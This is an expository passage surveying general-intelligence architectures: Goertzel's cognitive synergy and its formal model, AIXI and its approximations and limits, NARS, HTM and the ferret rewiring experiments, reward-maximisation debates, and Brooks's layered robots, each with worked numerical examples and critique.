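As an invented example, suppose that PLN is looking for a chain of five inferences and has ten options at each step, which gives 100,000 possible chains. If a second process rules out seven of the ten options at each step before PLN explores them, only 243 chains remain, because the savings multiply with each step.

| Step | Nodes with 10 options | Nodes with 3 options |
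|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 100 | 9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 27 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 81 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 243 |
| Total | 111,110 | 363 |

The search shrinks by a factor of about 300, not counting the second process's work. PLN calls that process 121 times, once at the start and once at each of the 120 nodes in the first four steps. If each call takes as much work as examining 20 nodes, the total rises from 363 nodes to the equivalent of 2,783, still about one-fortieth of the work of searching alone. If each call takes more work than examining about 915 nodes, PLN does better searching alone.

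The second process can also be wrong. If it keeps the right option 95% of the time, and only one five-step chain leads to the answer, PLN will miss the answer in about 23% of searches. The tree also still grows exponentially. With three options at each step, a search for a ten-step chain covers 88,572 nodes, compared with the 111,110 that PLN needed for five steps without help. So this much pruning roughly doubles the length of chain that PLN can search with a similar number of nodes. Whether that is enough for general intelligence depends on how long the chains need to be, which the argument for synergy doesn't establish.

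The saving also depends on where the second process helps. If the two processes run in parallel as separate programs and the system takes whichever answer comes first, PLN still has 111,110 nodes to examine, and the system does only as well as the better program. If PLN gets help only at the first step, it still has 33,333 nodes to examine. The number falls to 363 only if the second process works inside PLN's search, on half-finished chains.

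For this reason, Goertzel requires each process to be sensitive to the details of the others' internal representations and to respond without holding up the whole system. He contrasts this with an architecture that keeps the same processes in separate "black boxes". In a talk abstract published by IIIM, a research institute in Iceland, he calls such cooperation "a tall order" because different research communities developed the algorithms on different principles and tuned them for different tasks.

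### The formal model

*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* tries to make these ideas exact. Goertzel represents each cognitive process as a graph of the changes it makes to the system's state. For example, a system that has concluded that Bob is nice might change to one that has also concluded that he is helpful. Each process has a controller, which uses patterns in the system's history to estimate what the process should do next.

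A process is stuck when its controller sees no step that it can confidently expect to bring the system much closer to its goals. To put a number on this, Goertzel considers each pattern P that the system might come to contain, such as the conclusion that Bob is helpful, and multiplies four quantities between 0 and 1:

- g, the degree to which the system achieves its goals in likely near-future situations that contain P
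- c_g, the confidence in that estimate, which grows with the amount of evidence
- e, the controller's estimate of the probability that its process will bring P about with the resources available
- c_e, the confidence in that second estimate

The process's overall confidence is the largest product that any pattern gives. Without the subscripts for situation and time, its degree of stuckness is:

stuck = 1 − max_P (g · c_g · e · c_e)

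Suppose PLN's best pattern has values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The product is 0.18, so PLN's stuckness is 0.82. If MOSES has a pattern with 0.9 for all four, its stuckness is about 0.34, which looks high for a process with such good prospects. Multiplying four fractions raises every process's stuckness, so comparisons between processes are more useful than absolute numbers. The formula also relies on the controller's estimates. An overconfident process would have low stuckness even while it wasted the system's time, so the system would have no reason to send it help.

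Goertzel then defines two processes as synergetic when, much of the time, exactly one of them is stuck. His index of synergy is a weighted average of the probability of such cases across different degrees of stuckness. For three processes, he counts the cases in which all but one are stuck.

This index doesn't measure part of what he means by synergy. Suppose a computer had a chess program and a route planner, and was given only chess positions to play and journeys to plan. Each problem would stop exactly one of the two programs, so the pair would score very well, although neither could help the other. A high score shows that two processes have different weaknesses, which is also true of many unconnected modules.

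In the model, Goertzel conjectures that synergetic processes, which help each other, have many easily computed homomorphisms between their records. A homomorphism is a translation that preserves structure but may merge some details. He expects far fewer easily computed isomorphisms, which preserve everything. Processes need something in common to use each other's unfinished work, but if they matched too exactly, they would succeed and fail in the same situations.

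He then uses category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to compare two routes to the same conclusion. Let A be inference and B evolutionary learning. The conjecture is that, when the two have significant synergy, it will often be true that:

cost(translate A to B) + cost(step in B) + cost(translate B to A) ≪ cost(step in A)

The symbol ≪ means "is much less than". In Goertzel's example, the system has represented "Bob is nice" in the form that inference uses. It may take less computation to translate this into the form that evolutionary learning uses, reach "Bob is helpful" there and translate the result back than to get there by inference alone. With the invented search above, the right-hand side would be 111,110 nodes. The left-hand side would have to include the smaller search and all the calls and translations.

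The paper defines stuckness and the index but proves no theorem about synergy, and it leaves the claims about translations and how much computation they take as conjectures. Goertzel calls his application of the model to CogPrime "hand-wavy". He gives a reason to think that PLN and MOSES could exchange work. The Curry–Howard correspondence, an established result in logic, matches programs with proofs, so a translation between the two exists in principle. But the correspondence doesn't establish how much computation the translation takes, which is the subject of the conjecture.

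### The structures that should emerge

Goertzel wants synergy both to reduce the computation that search takes and to produce large-scale structures in CogPrime's memory. He says that CogPrime's success will depend largely on whether the structures he predicts form as its processes interact.

In the hierarchy, general patterns have some control over more specific ones, as "tall building" does over "tower" and "tower" does over "Eiffel Tower". The web of associations also links concepts that are far apart in the hierarchy. "Tower" and "snake", for example, share a long, thin shape, and the link between them might lead the agent to build a tower with a snake's head. Goertzel expects the two structures to align. If they do, the concepts near "tower" in the hierarchy will overlap with the concepts associated with it more than random sets of similar size would, and searching one structure will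 help with searching the other.

The self-model forms as the agent observes its own behaviour. After many building projects, it might include the agent's tendency to give up on large ones. If asked to build a huge tower, the agent could then reply that it will try but may not finish. Goertzel's formal paper treats the self-model as another source of help. Because the model is much smaller than the whole system, a problem too hard for the system might be manageable there in simplified form. Models of other people could help in a similar way, since an agent that can't predict what someone will do can consider what it would do in that person's place.

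Goertzel doesn't think these structures are inevitable. He says that PLN and pattern mining need not produce a hierarchy, but very probably will if the agent has to cope with a hierarchical environment. He also built biases towards all of these structures into the design. A hierarchy in a working CogPrime could therefore come from the environment or from those biases, with little help from synergy. To separate the causes, researchers could disconnect the processes from one another while keeping the environment and biases the same, and check whether the hierarchy still forms and still lines up with the associations.

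### Yudkowsky's interdependent subsystems

The idea that intelligence needs many cooperating parts is independent of Goertzel's particular algorithms. Yudkowsky (2002) argued for it in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter written for a book that Goertzel and Pennachin edited. He describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of interdependent subsystems, many of which are specialised for internal functions rather than for tasks in the outside world. He compares them to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the whole body rather than helping specifically with running down prey. Losing the heart stops the whole system instead of making it slightly less efficient.

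Yudkowsky blames AI's early failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain much of physics. He thinks this hope also affected which tools the field kept. Search trees, neural networks and genetic algorithms became standard partly because they are useful on their own. Researchers rarely reused the ideas in EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that could modify its own rules of thumb, and Yudkowsky guesses this was because its design was too complex to rebuild quickly.

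He adds that a supersystem works only if it has the right parts and they do the right things. So the argument doesn't favour CogPrime over any other collection of parts. The historical evidence is also limited, because fifty years of failures with single ideas showed what those ideas could do on the computers of the time, not what one of them might do with far more computing power.

Yudkowsky differs from Goertzel on what an early system should look like. He points out that evolution can't assemble a complicated organ all at once. If an eye needed five independent genes, and each was present in 20% of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have all five. A new part can spread only if it is useful alongside the parts that are already common. Human designers can plan ahead and add several parts at once, so Yudkowsky expects a successful project to begin with a crude version of every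 necessary subsystem. These may work together as "a complete but imbecilic mind" and then support further development. This suggests a fairly practical test, which is to build rough versions of all the parts first and look for weak but general ability.

### What partial results can show

Goertzel is less hopeful about early tests. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) imagine a human-level system that needs ten components. It might be dramatically impaired with eight of them and do hardly anything with six or seven. They claim only that general intelligence may behave roughly this way, not that real designs have such a sharp list of parts.

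Goertzel and Wigmore call a property "tricky" if it depends sensitively on the details of the system underneath. Their stronger hypothesis is that, for any given task, some much simpler special-purpose program will do better than a general intelligence with only six of its ten components. A component that has to work with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone, and they report that this matches their experience with OpenCog. If they are right, some narrow program will beat an unfinished general intelligence on any given test. In the "coffee test", a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and work out how to make coffee. Some researchers think only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others expect a narrow program to manage it.

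Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that developers needn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, since two-thirds of an AGI may be no more useful than two-thirds of a brain. They admit they have proved nothing. They also say they don't want to avoid testing and would celebrate a good measure of partial progress if anyone found one.

The hypothesis is plausible, but it makes CogPrime hard to evaluate before it is finished. If a correct design and a hopeless one both perform badly when 60% complete, then neither bad performance at that stage nor the years of work leading up to it are evidence of whether CogPrime is correct. The case for finishing the system then rests on the theoretical argument, including the untested claim about costs.

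Readers of the post suggested ways round the problem. Richard Loosemore, who had argued that small changes in a mind's mechanisms can have large effects on its behaviour, wanted each system to show a history of learning the skills it displayed. Goertzel replied that programmers could build in the final skills and have the system reveal them gradually. Russell Wallace proposed a test made up of many different tasks. Goertzel objected that the winner would depend on how the testers weighted the tasks.

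Galatzer-Levy, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since developed the idea of broad testing much further. Their paper, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. A Google post of March 2026 about the framework, also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI*, describes a procedure that uses unpublished test questions and compares a system with a representative sample of adults on each ability. Reporting abilities separately avoids some of the weighting problem. But Goertzel and Wigmore's objection still applies, because an unfinished CogPrime might score badly on all ten faculties whether or not it was close to working.

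By 2012 Goertzel had a more practical answer. He wrote that his team didn't need a test that would convince sceptics, because it could judge its progress from what it knew about its own approach. He proposed measuring progress by preschool skills, such as using a stick to get a ball out of a corner, or experimenting to find how to hold a ramp so that a block slides down fast. Such a list can guide a development team, but an outsider who doubts the theory has less reason to accept it, because the theory determines which skills count as progress.

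A better measurement would give PLN and MOSES the same problems and the same computing budget twice, first with the connections between them and then without. Researchers could record how often PLN gets stuck, how often MOSES helps it continue, and how much computation the calls and translations take. A narrow program can't score well on this comparison, because the result depends on the difference that the connections make. If using MOSES regularly took more computation than carrying on with PLN, Goertzel's conjecture about computation would fail for that pair.

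Goertzel could reply that one pair of processes without synergy would be weak evidence against the theory, since he and Monroe say that a highly synergetic set of ten processes may contain no highly synergetic set of five. But he also looks for synergy in pairs. *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, 2011) discusses how it appears in the algorithms for learning skills and facts, and the 2012 overview explains most of the expected synergies by describing how one process helps another. If finding synergy in a pair supports the theory, failing to find it must count at least slightly against the theory, and failure in most of the pairs would count heavily.

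A failure of the complete system would be even stronger evidence. If a team connected every part on Goertzel's list, tuned and taught the system, and found that it did no better than the same parts unconnected, nobody could blame a missing component. Goertzel could still blame the way the team had connected the parts, as he did with earlier integrations, unless he had said in advance how the parts should fit together and how much tuning was reasonable.

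### Could one system learn the same division of labour?

Even if the argument for synergy is right, a programmer may not have to supply the specialised processes. One learning system, trained on enough varied problems, might develop parts that specialise in different kinds of knowledge and help one another. The brain, Goertzel's favourite example, acquired its division of labour through evolution, without a designer.

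His formal model also allows for this, because he identifies a process by the changes it makes to the system's state, regardless of its origin. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* he applies the model to the exchange between working memory and long-term memory. He even applies it to the "sub-selves" of one person, which nobody programs, such as a pushy one that gets stuck in a quarrel and a more agreeable one that finds a way out.

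Goertzel argues that separate processes are more efficient, and the argument has some merit. A designer who already knows that logic suits facts and programs suit skills saves the system from having to discover this, which could take an enormous amount of training. On the other hand, parts that develop together can adapt to one another's signals from the start. Translating between them might then take little computation, a condition that Goertzel's designers have to meet by hand.

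Whether to design the division of labour or let the system learn it depends on the price of computing relative to the price of expert work. In his 2012 overview, Goertzel explicitly based his judgement that specialised processes were necessary on the computing resources available at the time.

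## What does it mean to build a mind around one algorithm?

Researchers have tried building single-algorithm designs around four different principles: a formula for the best possible action, a logic, a supposed learning rule of the brain's cortex, and the procedure that adjusts the connections of a neural network. They even disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should mention computing resources. Hutter ignored limits on these resources in AIXI, while Wang designed NARS around them.

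### AIXI: a formula for the best action

Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but it wouldn't do the same for driving a car. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains that this is because nobody has defined the driving problem exactly. He offers AIXI as a definition that would cover it. An agent acts in cycles, and after each action it receives an observation and a numerical reward. It wants as much reward as possible, and it assumes only that its environment behaves like some computer program. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice at time t as:

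a*_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + … + r_{t+m}] · Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_{t+m}) = o_1r_1…o_{t+m}r_{t+m}} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, turned into a number.
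- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, given what it did, and that go on to produce the future under consideration.
- The square brackets add up the rewards from now until m steps ahead.
- The alternating Σ and max signs make up the plan. AIXI averages over what it might observe after each action, and assumes that it will pick the best action at each later step.
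- argmax returns the first action of the best plan. AIXI takes it, receives a new observation and reward, and calculates again.

As a toy case, suppose that only two programs fit the agent's history, one of 3 bits and one of 5.

| Program | Weight | Share of total | Action A pays | Action B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 |

If the agent looks one step ahead, A is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and B is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI takes A. It would prefer B only if B's reward in the second world were more than 4.

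AIXI has no separate learning rule. If A yields no reward, that result contradicts the 3-bit program, which drops out of the sum, and AIXI switches to B. AIXI already accounts for this when it plans. With two steps left, starting with A has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, because AIXI can switch to B after the first step. If it had to take A both times, the expected reward would be only 1.6.

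Hutter measures learning by the number of cycles it takes and ignores computing time, which leads to some odd results. Given a public key and an encrypted message, AIXI could decrypt the message in very few cycles, because "find the prime factors of the key and use them" is a short program. The program would run for longer than anyone could wait, but that time doesn't count.

### Why nobody can run AIXI

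The last sum covers infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without producing the next observation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs in advance. Hutter described AIXI as "only asymptotically computable", which suggests that longer and longer calculations would approach the right choice. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this does not hold for AIXI as usually defined. A version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best one can be approximated by longer calculations, but the user would never know when the answer had settled.

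Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only agent programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program must estimate its own future reward, and AIXItl uses only programs proven never to overestimate it. It runs these programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

AIXItl takes on the order of t·2^l steps per cycle, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the time limit for each program. One hundred bits is less than 13 characters of ordinary text, but about 1.3 × 10^30 programs have that length. A machine that could run 10^18 of them per second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action. Before the first cycle, AIXItl also has to check every possible proof up to a chosen length, which Hutter expects to take far longer. Even then, it is only guaranteed to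 match or beat programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward.

### What an approximation learned

Veness and colleagues gave up universality to get an agent that ran on an ordinary workstation. The agent uses small trees instead of all programs to predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits, and it averages the trees' predictions, giving simpler trees more weight. A full ten-step plan with four actions and 16 possible observations has about 10^18 branches, so the agent instead simulates a few hundred possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

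They tested it on nine problems without telling it the rules. It came close to the best possible score on eight of them, including mazes, a poker game with three cards, and tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random. The experience it needed ranged from 2,500 cycles for one maze to five million for the poker game.

The ninth problem, by far the largest, was a version of Pacman in which the agent could sense only nearby walls, food and any ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

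In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter calls this a practical breakthrough that finally muted the criticism that his theory was only a theory. Learning all these games from rewards alone was a real achievement for one agent, but the researchers chose its memory length and planning horizon separately for each problem. They also made it explore by taking random actions, because exploring as AIXI's formula recommends took too much computing. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

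Much of the agent's success came from prediction. When the researchers replaced its planner with a simpler one that compared only the next actions, the scores hardly changed on most problems. The large exception was a game in which the agent started on a chair and had to open whichever of two doors did not hide a tiger. It could hear where the tiger was only while seated, but had to stand up before it could open a door. In this game, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. The researchers attributed the similar scores on the other problems to how modest those problems were.

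Later theorists removed long-range planning from the ideal agent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, which chooses its current action by predicting its own future actions instead of searching for the best ones. This may be closer to how people plan, since we also don't know exactly what we will do later. However, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that Self-AIXI doesn't always converge to AIXI, so self-prediction can't replace planning in every environment.

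### The trouble with choosing a language

The obvious objection to AIXI is the amount of computation it needs, but Hutter could reply that an ideal needn't be practical. A more damaging objection is that the ideal itself depends on the choice of the machine U, which determines the language programs are written in and therefore their length. Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI depended on this choice only slightly. The choice is fairly harmless for pure prediction, because changing U adds at most a fixed number of errors, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that nothing similar holds for an agent that acts.

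Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable way of behaving, however foolish, they can choose a language that gives a very high weight to one environment. This environment looks normal as long as the agent behaves in that way, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. An agent with this prior never deviates, so it never finds out that deviating would not actually end its reward.

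Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior gives the threatening environment a weight of 0.91 and all the normal environments together 0.09. Obedience earns an average of 0.2 in either case. Even if another action would earn the maximum reward of 1 in a normal environment, AIXI values it at only 0.09, so it obeys.

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory". Depending on the language chosen, almost any computable policy can score close to the maximum on the intelligence measure that AIXI was supposed to maximize, and AIXI can score close to the minimum. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not set AIXI apart.

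These languages are contrived, and extra exploration can reduce the problem. But there is no agreed definition of which languages are natural for AIXI, so the designer's choice of language amounts to built-in knowledge. Useful knowledge can also make a less general agent better. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by a universal agent that had to learn about Earth from scratch, when Google's self-driving system already contained knowledge about roads.

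Hutter accepts much of this as engineering advice. A robot that starts with no knowledge may let its battery run flat before it learns that batteries matter, so he thinks it needs some built-in abilities. He also agrees that practical systems should start with special-purpose algorithms, probably many of them. This position is close to Goertzel's, although Hutter still thinks a single formula captures intelligence in theory.

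### NARS: one logic under limited resources

Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, for an agent that never has enough knowledge or computing time. New evidence can overturn anything it believes, and questions can arrive at any moment. Such an agent can't aim for AIXI's perfect choice. For Wang, reasoning means using past experience to predict the future and limited resources to meet unlimited demands.

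NARS stores statements such as "robins are birds" with two numbers, frequency and confidence. In his 2013 book *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, Wang defines frequency as the share of the evidence that is positive, and confidence as w/(w + k), where w is the total amount of evidence and k is a constant, usually 1. One observation gives a confidence of 0.5 and nine give 0.9. No finite amount of evidence gives a confidence of 1, so the system can revise any belief it has learned from experience.

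Suppose NARS stores the statements "robins are birds" and "robins fly", each with a confidence of 0.9. It infers by induction that birds fly. This conclusion counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of a piece of evidence, which gives a confidence of only 0.45. If independent evidence about sparrows adds another 0.81, the total is 1.62 and the confidence rises to 0.62.

Deduction in NARS multiplies the frequencies of the two premises. For the block staircases described earlier, this gives a frequency of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, compared with PLN's 0.75. NARS leaves out the flimsy staircases that hold, so its calculation doesn't require the overall proportion of structures that are sturdy.

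Wang uses the same logic for learning, planning and the rest of cognition. A plan, for example, is a chain of inferences about which operations lead to a goal. In each short cycle, NARS picks a few related items from memory and applies the rules that fit them. Items with higher priority are more likely to be picked. Because it works in short cycles, NARS can give its best answer so far at any time. When memory fills up, it forgets the items with the lowest priority.

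This means each step takes little computation, but it doesn't ensure that NARS takes useful steps. A system can make thousands of justified inferences about birds while leaving a question about staircases unanswered. The combinatorial explosion that troubles PLN becomes a problem of setting priorities, which the logic alone doesn't solve. Wang's plan for building NARS reflects this. At each of its four stages, he extends the logic and then adjusts the memory and control to suit it. So the claim that NARS runs on one algorithm applies better to its rules of inference than to the whole system.

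Raw perception is also harder for NARS to handle than facts about birds. A camera image contains millions of numbers, and a reasoner that works through statements a few at a time would need a very efficient way to summarise them. Goertzel used a separate neural network for this in CogPrime. To remain unified, Wang's approach would have to summarise the image using the same logic it uses for reasoning.

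### One algorithm in the cortex?

The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, looks similar from one region to another. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all its regions perform the same basic operation and differ mainly in what they are connected to. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, made this the basis of his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, written with Sandra Blakeslee. If Mountcastle was right, engineers could find one algorithm and apply it to vision, language and planning.

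Hawkins's company Numenta developed the idea into Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM). Wang quotes the project's description of the neocortex as a memory system that has structure at birth but almost no knowledge, and that learns to predict its input. In HTM's model of sequence memory, only a small fraction of the cells are active at once. When a cell recognises a pattern that usually comes just before its input, it becomes ready to fire. If the expected input arrives, the prepared cells fire first and suppress their neighbours. If the input is unexpected, whole columns of cells fire, and the model strengthens connections so that it can predict the sequence next time. The same note activates different cells in different melodies, so the model can distinguish the melodies.

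The best-known evidence for a common algorithm comes from an experiment on ferrets. In a 1988 paper in *Science*, Sur, Garraghty and Roe reported removing the usual targets of nerve fibres from the eye in newborn ferrets and cutting off the normal input to a relay station for hearing. The fibres grew into that relay station, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex, where cells began to respond to light.

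In a 2000 *Nature* paper, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found that the rewired auditory cortex of ferrets had developed groups of cells that preferred edges at particular angles, as the visual cortex does, though in a less orderly map. In a second *Nature* paper that year, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could use the visual signals sent to this cortex. They rewired one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light shown only to the normal hemisphere. When they later showed a light to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light.

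So a region that normally handles sound can learn to handle sight, and its input strongly shapes what it becomes. This is good evidence against a fixed, separate program for each sense, but weaker evidence for one algorithm across the whole cortex. The surgeons operated on newborn animals, and the rewired cortex never worked as well as normal visual cortex. Vision and hearing are both senses, so the experiments didn't test whether the regions used for planning or language work in the same way. They also didn't identify the learning rule, so they would support many rival theories as well as HTM.

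Even if the whole cortex uses one algorithm, the brain also has a hippocampus, a cerebellum and basal ganglia, which have different structures and contribute to memory, movement and the choice of actions. Someone who copied the cortical algorithm would still have to explain what these other parts do, or show that a machine can manage without them.

### Training a network on one objective

Engineers don't need to know the brain's learning rule to train an artificial network. They choose a number to minimise, called the loss, and use gradient descent, which changes every connection weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

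new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is a small step size. One example is a network with a single weight, w, which multiplies its input. The input is 2, the correct output is 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2, so the squared error is 16 and the slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With η = 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. A large network updates billions of weights this way at once.

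A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one quarter gives two bits. These losses determine how far a program could compress the text using the model's predictions, so a model that predicts better allows more compression.

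This links language models to AIXI, whose predictions are based on short programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this kind of training as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression, and argues that the theory shows no fundamental barrier to taking the current approach much further. It also acknowledges that AIXI's theory isn't the main driver of modern AI. The comparison explains why one training objective could produce broad abilities, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will find the short programs that AIXI would weight most heavily.

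### Is reward enough?

Prediction gives a network no goals of its own. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving a different objective, the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that needs to eat, for example, has to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and deal with other squirrels. Silver and his colleagues suggest that a powerful learner with a simple reward in a rich enough environment would develop all these abilities without anyone specifying a separate objective for each one.

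Silver had worked on the Monte Carlo version of AIXI, and AIXI shows why the hypothesis is attractive. An agent that maximised reward perfectly would learn whatever helped it to do so. But a real agent might not learn those abilities in a reasonable time, and Silver and his co-authors offered no guarantee about how much experience it would need. The squirrel's learning during one lifetime is a poor guide to how much a system starting from scratch would need, because the squirrel's brain also comes from a very long evolutionary history.

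In 2022, Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied with *Scalar reward is not enough*, which objects to putting everything an agent should care about into one number. A household robot might have to trade speed against safety, and its owner might later want a different balance. A robot that learned only from a combined score may then have to learn again, whereas one that tracks speed and safety separately can adjust. This is a strong objection to using a single score in practice, but a weaker one to the original hypothesis, because an environment that rewarded flexibility could in principle lead an agent to track the separate quantities itself.

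In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, found a mathematical limit on what some rewards can express. Suppose a robot on a grid may go in any direction but must never change direction. A reward that depends only on the robot's current position and action can't express this rule. If always going left and always going right both earn the maximum, then both moves must be best in every square, so a robot that mixes them also earns the maximum. Letting the reward depend on the robot's earlier moves solves this example. The result therefore limits a common kind of reward but doesn't refute the broader hypothesis.

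In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that imitating human data was reaching its limits and that agents should learn mostly from long streams of their own experience. They proposed basing rewards on measurable effects in the world, such as a person's resting heart rate or exam results. They cited AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

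They also allowed people to shape the reward. A neural network could combine many measurements into one score, and a user's feedback could change how it combined them. This answers part of Vamplew's objection, because the balance is no longer fixed. It also complicates the slogan, since the system now has to learn what to reward as well as how to earn it. Choosing a score that captures what people want remains a separate problem.

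### The learner and what it learns

Gradient descent changes a network's weights, and the trained network then carries out some other procedure, which nobody wrote. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied small networks trained to add numbers on a circle, as when four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Some networks represented the numbers as angles and added the angles. Others averaged two points on the circle and worked out the answer from the result, and some ran several procedures side by side. Gradient descent trained all of them, but changes to a network's design could switch it from one solution to another.

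One learning algorithm can therefore produce several procedures in a single network. These networks only did addition, so the study doesn't show whether training could also produce the specialised, cooperating processes that Goertzel wants designers to supply.

It can also be hard to distinguish what a system learns from what its designers build in. Hutter notes that someone could give AIXI a set of special-purpose algorithms as its first observation. This would not change AIXI's formula, but he thinks it would be cheating to say that nobody had put special-purpose algorithms into the system.

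## How could intelligence emerge from simple interacting elements?

Researchers have built emergentist designs from robot reflexes, programs that copy themselves, grids of identical cells, and code fragments that react like chemicals. Each produced behaviour or structure that nobody had written into any single part. None came close to general intelligence, and researchers have repeatedly found it hard to combine structures that form at one level into anything more complex.

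### Brooks's layered robots

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes how most researchers in the mid-1980s divided a mobile robot's control program into sensing, planning and execution systems. The sensing system built a model of the world, and the planner used the model to decide what to do. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, spent more and more of his effort estimating how far the model had drifted from the real room. Insects get around well with very few neurons, so he guessed that evolution had started with direct connections from perception to action.

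His paper *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) proposed building a robot's controller in layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour, and a higher layer can override a lower one without switching it off. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes three layers for his first robot, Allen, which measured distances by sonar:

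1. The first layer avoids obstacles. Each sonar echo counts as a push away from the object, and the push weakens with the square of the distance, so a chair one metre away pushes four times as hard as a chair two metres away. Allen adds up the pushes and moves in the resulting direction if the total is large enough. A separate reflex stops the robot if something is right in front of it.
2. The second layer makes Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so it picks a random direction and adds the pushes from obstacles to it. The result replaces the first layer's steering command, but the reflex that stops the robot keeps working.
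3. The third layer looks for distant places and heads towards them. Its heading replaces the random one. Obstacles still push the robot off course, so this layer estimates from the wheels how far Allen has actually travelled and sends corrections.

In the later form of the architecture, a higher layer overrides a lower one by sending its own messages along the same wire. Each message blocks the lower layer for two clock ticks, which is less than a tenth of a second on most of the robots. If the higher layer stops sending, the lower one regains control, so a robot with a fault in its exploring layer should still be able to wander without hitting things.

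With only the first layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room and scurried away when someone approached. A later robot, Herbert, went into people's offices and took empty soda cans from their desks. Its behaviours sent one another no messages. When the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to search, and when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

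No single module had the job of fetching cans, so this counts as emergence, but Brooks's team had chosen the modules with cans in mind. Brooks acknowledges that useful behaviour is not guaranteed to emerge, but says that careful design often produces it, much as a well-chosen rule of thumb often keeps a conventional search manageable.

Toto, another of the robots, is a partial answer to the obvious objection that reflexes can't support anything like memory. Whenever it recognised a new landmark, a small group of its processes began to represent that place and linked itself to the groups for neighbouring places. When a person pressed a button to send Toto somewhere, activation spread from the goal through the links until it reached the robot's current position. The linked groups formed a map that Toto could follow, although no central program stored the map or planned a route.

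In 1990, Brooks listed problems the approach had not solved, including how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together productively and how to automate the design of the behaviours and the connections between them. The number of possible conflicts grows quickly. Twelve behaviours form 66 pairs that might interfere with each other, and a hundred form 4,950. People can't build a mind with thousands of behaviours as long as they have to design each connection by hand.

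Oren Etzioni argued in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that software agents could work in a real environment, such as an operating system or a database, at much lower cost. His objection applies to Brooks's choice of environment but not to the layered design.

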